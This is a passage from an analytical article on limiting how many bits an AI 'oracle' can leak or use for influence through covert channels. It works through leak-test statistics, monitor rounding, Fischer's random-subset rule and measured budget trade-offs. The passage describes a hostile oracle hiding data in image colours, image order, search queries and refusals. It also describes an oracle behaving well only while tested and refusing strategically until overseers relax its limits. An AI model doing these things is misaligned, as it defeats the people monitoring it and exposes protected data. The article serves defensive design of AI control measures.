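The first two figures use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the rule is less accurate for small samples. Metere ran 20 trials per channel and setting. Yuan and colleagues reported the 6.1% limit for ADLER based on 48 hidden-code sessions with no leak outside the answer. Even 3,000 trials without a leak would be consistent with ten leaks in the next 10,000 sessions.

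The rule assumes that the testers would have recognized a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which discusses the rule for medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. In a leak test, a message that the decoder can't read counts as no leak, although another decoder might have read it.

The trials must also resemble later use. If the oracle can recognize a test, it could behave well until the test is over, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

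### Encoders outside the tested set

One of Metere's experiments shows how much a test's result depends on the choice of encoder. A digital image stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and changing the last one makes no visible difference. When the monitor rounded colours to 128 levels, a decoder reading the last digit did no better than guessing, but one reading the second-last digit still recovered every bit. If Metere had tested only the first encoder, the defence would have scored 100% even though the channel was still open.

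Metere therefore chose 64 levels, which stopped both encoders. But Metere acknowledges that an encoder using the third-last digit would still work, so the result of zero for this channel applies only to the two tested ways of hiding data in the colours.

The limit on brightness is stronger because it comes from counting the possible levels. The monitor rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, no matter which encoder is used.

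Metere's treatment of image order is less convincing. The monitor sorts unsigned images by a fingerprint calculated from their contents, and Metere counts the order as 0 bits. But the agent chooses the contents, so it can influence the fingerprints and therefore the order. Four images can appear in 24 orders, so a cautious count would be 4.6 bits.

Text has the same weakness. Metere describes the entropy scanner's estimates as upper bounds because they deliberately overcount, but they cover only content that the scanner flags as suspicious. A search query of eight ordinary words may carry up to 125 bits without being flagged. A budget based on these estimates would therefore limit some kinds of hidden data but not the total.

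Rephrasing can't solve this either, because an accurate rewrite preserves the meaning. If a message names one of 32 compounds, the 5 bits that identify the compound survive any accurate rewording. Information can also leave through an agent's actions, and four existing defences barely reduced what Liang and colleagues could learn from which pages agents chose.

Like refusals and blocked runs, the monitor's cancellations can carry information. The test can miss this information because Metere gives the decoder an empty text whenever the monitor cancels a message.

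### Checking a claimed budget

Official guidance has long combined analysis with testing. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) sets four tasks: find the channels, determine the highest rate of each, handle them under a clear policy, and produce evidence that this has worked. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a more recent US standard, with options to test which channels an attacker could exploit and to measure them in the system's normal environment. Laboratory measurements may differ significantly from those taken in real use, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-31(3) Measure Bandwidth In Operational Environments*.

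Anyone judging a claimed budget for a browsing oracle can ask:

1. **Which channels and observers does it include?** The list should name any that the designers left out on purpose.
2. **How precise is the observer's clock?** Any limit on timing should state this.
3. **Does it count failures?** These include refusals, cancelled messages, retries and sessions that stop early.
4. **Does the total carry over?** Sessions, copies of the system and destinations that could share data should all draw on one budget. An allowance that refills has no fixed total.
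5. **Does the figure come from a count or a test?** A count should state its assumptions, and a test should describe its encoders and decoders.
6. **How small a leak could the test detect?** The answer requires the number of independent trials, the length of the secrets and a confidence interval.
7. **Did the testers use the installed system?** They should record what leaves it from outside the gateway, under normal load, and repeat the test after any change to the software.

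## Deciding how many bits to allow

A company that can enforce and test a 45-bit limit still has to decide whether 45 bits is safe. That depends on the harm it is worried about. Ten bits of an encryption key are little help in guessing the rest, but a trader can learn from a single bit whether a drug trial succeeded.

### Reference points

| Bits | What they are enough to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reveal or decide the answer to any yes-or-no question |
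| 5 | Name one of 32 compounds |
| 20 | Reveal a random six-digit code |
| 33 | Single out one living person |
| 128 | Reveal an encryption key of a common length |

*Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) gives the figure for a living person as 33 bits, enough to distinguish about 8.6 billion people, slightly more than are alive. EFF, a digital rights group, shows that ordinary facts soon add up to this. A birthday (without the year) carries 8.5 bits, an address in one small postal district of Louisville, Kentucky, 23.8, and gender 1, for a total of 33.3.

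In the strictest live version of the worked session, outsiders can receive 40 bits, which is enough for the oracle to identify anyone on Earth to them. If they already knew that the person was one of 500 patients in a drug trial, the oracle would need only 9 bits.

Encryption keys are much harder to leak. The US standards agency NIST still approves symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one key, if it provides at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). If the oracle sent 40 bits of a 128-bit key in one session, 88 would remain unknown, and a computer testing a trillion keys per second could take almost ten million years to try every remaining key. But after three such sessions, only 8 bits would be unknown, leaving 256 keys to try. The company therefore has to set a limit for the whole life of the key as well as for each session.

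### From a budget to a guessing probability

For a secret with *m* equally likely values, the company can choose the highest acceptable chance *r* that an observer guesses it in one try. Since *N* possible traces can raise that chance at most *N*-fold, the largest safe capacity is

log₂(r × m) bits.

If a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that an observer guesses a six-digit code, it can allow log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the observer gets three tries, the limit falls by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

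A budget measured as departure from a reference process has to be much smaller, because it limits an average and so allows a full leak in a few sessions. From a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, the largest safe budget is

r log₂(r × m) + (1 − r) log₂[(1 − r) / (1 − 1/m)] bits.

| Acceptable chance of guessing a six-digit code | Limit on capacity | Limit on departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.009 bits |
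| 1 in 100 | 13.3 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 16.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

Limiting capacity can't protect a yes-or-no secret, because even the smallest useful channel has two options, which is enough to reveal the whole secret. A departure budget can be a fraction of a bit, and a budget of 0.029 bits would hold the observer's chance of guessing the secret to at most 60%. If that is too high, the company has to withhold the secret from the oracle.

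### From leakage to a number of queries

The company may also want to know how many queries an attacker would need. For a secret with *K* equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin give the minimum as

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I,

where ε is the attacker's permitted chance of error and *I* is the leakage per query in bits. For a six-digit code and a 10% chance of error, the top of the fraction is 16.9.

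| Leakage per query | Fewest queries for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 5 |
| 1 bit | 17 |
| 0.1 bits | 170 |
| 0.01 bits | 1,694 |

These are minimums, and some attackers will need more. If each reply can take only two forms, the guessing formula gives a higher minimum. Seventeen replies allow at most a 13% chance of guessing the code, and a 90% chance requires 20 replies. The query formula is more useful when replies are long but reveal little about the secret on average.

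The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The secret stays the same throughout. If the company changes a code after every ten one-bit leaks, an observer never has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the current one.
- The system uses fresh randomness for each reply.
- The leakage per query is the highest possible at any stage of the attack. One reply might contain a password that makes the next reply far more revealing.

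The formula also doesn't account for lucky attackers. In the earlier example, an oracle sends the whole code in a random 1% of sessions, an average of 0.2 bits per session. The formula correctly implies that an observer needs at least 85 sessions for a 90% chance of success, but the observer has a 1% chance of receiving the code in the first session.

Measured leakage can make a system look safer than it is. Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates are lower bounds, so the true leakage could be higher and an attack could take fewer queries. They also found that making a model's wording less random reduced leakage and slowed attacks. This may help against accidental leaks, but a hostile oracle could still choose its words to carry a message.

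### Fischer's random subset

None of these formulas applies to influence, where there may be no secret to guess. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal was to keep messages shorter than *K*, the shortest harmful message, but nobody knows how to calculate *K*. In 2024 Simon Fischer proposed a method that permits long answers and limits the oracle's freedom to choose among them:

1. The company defines what counts as a good enough answer and writes a program to check for it.
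2. It draws a random rule that admits one in every *m* possible answers.
3. The oracle must find an answer that is both good enough and admitted by the rule.
4. The company checks both conditions and discards anything else.

The rule can use a hash function to give every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1 in a random-looking way, then admit only answers numbered 0.

Fischer assumes that an answer is dangerous only if the oracle carefully designed it to serve some other goal, and that such answers are rare among the good enough ones. If there are *S* good enough answers and *D* of them are dangerous, the company picks an *m* that is much larger than *D* but smaller than *S*. The chance that the rule admits any dangerous answer is at most *D*/*m*. About *S*/*m* good enough answers remain, and the chance that none remain is less than *m*/*S*.

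For example, suppose the company wants a manufacturing process for one of its compounds and has a simulator that can check the cost. Imagine that 2⁴⁰ processes (about a trillion) are cheap enough and 2²⁰ of these (about a million) are dangerous.

| *m* | Highest chance of admitting a dangerous process | Good enough processes left, on average | Selection bits | Highest chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
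| 2³⁰ | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2³⁴ | 1 in 16,384 | 64 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 2³⁶ | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 2³⁸ | 1 in 262,144 | 4 | 2 | 25% |

Selection bits measure how much choice the oracle has, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options open to it. A description of the process might take thousands of bits, but if only 16 processes qualify, the oracle's choice among them carries only 4 bits.

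Fischer's method depends on checking that answers are good enough. Suppose a gateway applied a random rule with *m* = 2¹⁶ to the eight-word search queries in the worked session, without checking whether they made sense. If a million sensible queries existed, the rule would leave an honest oracle about 15 to choose from. An oracle willing to send nonsense could still send 109 bits per query. The method therefore suits designs, programs and proofs, which a company can test, better than open-ended research.

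Choosing *m* is also difficult. Fischer admits having no precise procedure but expects dangerous answers to be so much rarer than good ones that a wide range of values would work. The company could estimate the number of good answers from similar, easier problems with known solutions.

### If many acceptable answers are unsafe

One critic objected that acceptable answers are often unsafe even without any scheming. Suppose an oracle designs the computer system for a cancer research project and can choose between two respectable databases, one of which users often forget to protect with a password. If the oracle chooses that one every time, it makes a data leak much more likely with a single bit of influence, and reviewers see nothing suspicious in the plan.

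Another commenter replied, and Fischer agreed, that the oracle in this example can set the one bit that matters. Under the random rule, if two plans remain, the oracle picks between two complete plans selected at random. It can't change only the database in one of them.

Let *q* be the share of good enough answers that are unsafe. If the oracle has *n* randomly selected answers to choose from, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

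| Share of answers that are unsafe | With 2 answers (1 bit) | With 16 answers (4 bits) | With 1,024 answers (10 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

The critic is right if unsafe answers are common, since even a random choice would then be dangerous, and Fischer is right if they are very rare. Each extra bit at most doubles the risk, so a company that accepts a risk of *r* can allow log₂(r/q) bits, where *q* is the probability that a random choice is unsafe. The same formula applies to guessing one of *m* equally likely secrets, with *q* equal to 1/*m*.

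The same rule applies to a fixed list. If a random choice among the 32 compounds would cause a serious accident 0.1% of the time, an oracle choosing the worst one could raise the risk to at most 3.2%. But testing can rarely show that *q* is small enough to allow many bits. Even 3,000 harmless random answers would show only that *q* is probably below 0.1%. A company that accepted a 1% risk could then allow about 3.3 bits, less than the 5 bits in the answer.

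Fischer replied to the critic that forgotten passwords are an ordinary security problem, much easier to manage than a superintelligent opponent. The company could keep the oracle's machine offline, for example. The critic answered that people have connected powerful models to the internet anyway, and Fischer agreed that the method can't solve that problem. Fischer also limits the method to modest tasks. Another critic doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for very ambitious tasks, which may require technology that is itself dangerous.

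### Refusing to answer

As with a fixed list, the option to refuse adds little to the count when many answers qualify. But if only one answer qualifies, the option to refuse raises the count from 0 bits to 1. A commenter pointed out that an oracle could spread a message over many questions by choosing which to refuse, and about 8,000 refusals or replies would carry a kilobyte.

Fischer agreed, and thought the danger could be even greater if people kept asking new questions or relaxed the rule after a refusal. An oracle might claim to have found nothing until the company lowered *m* enough to admit a dangerous answer. If the company draws a new rule after each refusal, the oracle can also keep refusing until a rule admits a dangerous process. With *m* = 2³⁶ in the example, ten draws raise the highest chance of admitting one from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in 6,554.

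Fischer's remedy is to give the same question to different oracles. If one finds an answer that another withheld, the company can scrap or retrain the oracle that withheld it. This fails if all the oracles independently adopt the same strategy, which Fischer considers possible. A simpler precaution is to set *m* and the number of attempts in advance and accept that some questions will go unanswered.

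### How much usefulness a smaller budget costs

A budget of zero bits would be safest, but it would make the oracle useless. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for AI agents that share private information with each other. Under their system, Minimum-Necessary Communication, an agent looks at a list of possible messages and sends the one with the lowest estimated risk that still lets the recipient do its job.

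Their budget is measured in estimated risk, so a budget of 0.5 allows 0.5 units of estimated risk, not half a bit. A model estimates the risk of everything disclosed so far, and the ledger deducts any increase in that estimate caused by each new message. An agent using a secret code might therefore send many bits in messages that the model rated harmless.

The researchers ran 600 tasks at each budget, using three small language models. They measured leakage as the extra accuracy that the best of five attackers gained from seeing the agents' internal messages as well as the public result.

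| Budget (risk units) | Tasks completed | Attacker's extra accuracy | Cases where the system declined to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 increased task completion by almost 13 points. Doubling it from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage without improving completion. On average, the agents used only 0.56 units of the largest budget, but a hostile agent could have used all of it. The paper's main comparison reports a success rate of only 47.3% for a version with a cumulative budget, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

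*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern. It gives a cloud AI only coarse descriptions of private files, such as "authentication module", and each file has its own disclosure budget. Plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 with a quarter of the default budget, 0.64 with half and 0.80 with three-quarters. The full default did not improve it further. By contrast, ADLER solved few arithmetic problems until its budget was large, so a company has to measure the trade-off for its own tasks.

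PlanTwin's units aren't bits either. Revealing a file's type counts as 0.5 units and revealing its role counts as 2. In a test with 15 candidate files, knowing the type raised an attacker's chance of picking the right one from 6.7% to 33.5%, a min-entropy leakage of 2.3 bits. Adding the role raised it to 78.6%, or 3.6 bits in all. Even if the role alone would have revealed all 3.6 bits, the type should have counted for more than half as many units as the role, not a quarter.

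These results suggest that the company could set the limit by first finding the smallest budget at which honest work stops improving, then calculating the largest budget that its tolerance for harm allows. If the first budget is smaller, the company should use it, since extra bits would help only a hostile oracle. If the second is smaller, the task needs a different design, such as one that uses a stored copy of the web.

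### One cap, or several

| Kind of cap | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One hard cap on everything that leaves | Limits both leakage and influence | Has to suit the most sensitive data |
| A separate cap for each observer | Leaves more room for useful work | Fails if observers pool what they receive |
| A cap that depends on the data's sensitivity | Can be strict about a password and generous about public facts | Needs correct labels and doesn't limit influence |

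Google designed a cap per observer for a Chrome feature that let a website use data stored across different sites to choose which of several pages to show, without seeing the data directly. As Google's *Select a URL with Shared Storage* explains, each site that used the feature had a budget of 12 bits per day, and a choice among eight pages used log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The browser deducted these bits only when the user moved on from the selected page to a new one. Google's *Shared Storage and Select URL updates* describes two further budgets for each page load, which restricted how often a page could use the feature.

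A daily cap that counts each observer separately is weak if observers pool their data. Three sites could together receive 36 bits in a day, more than the 33 needed to single out one person. A single site could receive as much in three days.

Chrome's developers also had to correct a rule that deducted only 1 bit from the budget when a choice failed. According to Chromium's *[shared storage] charge log(|url|) bits budget regardless of script success/failure*, a website that wanted the first page on its list could deliberately cause a failure and use fewer bits. The developers changed the code to deduct the full amount whether or not the choice succeeds.

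PlanTwin's design allows a different cap for each file, depending on its type and sensitivity. This suits a company whose files contain both passwords and published results. But files that many tasks need can run out of budget. When Yu and colleagues ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets, average plan quality barely changed overall, but it fell from 0.75 to 0.52 on coding tasks. The system also hid eight items completely once they had gone over budget, and an observer can learn something from a missing item, just as from a refusal.

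A company can combine the caps by setting one hard limit on the total for all observers and stricter limits for particular secrets. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that an outsider guesses a six-digit code in the laboratory notes. The limit for that code is then about 10 bits for as long as the code is in use, so the 40 bits that outsiders can receive in one reduced session are too many. Even if each menu were cut to two queries, a single session would use all 10 bits. Removing the code from the notes would protect it without restricting the searches.
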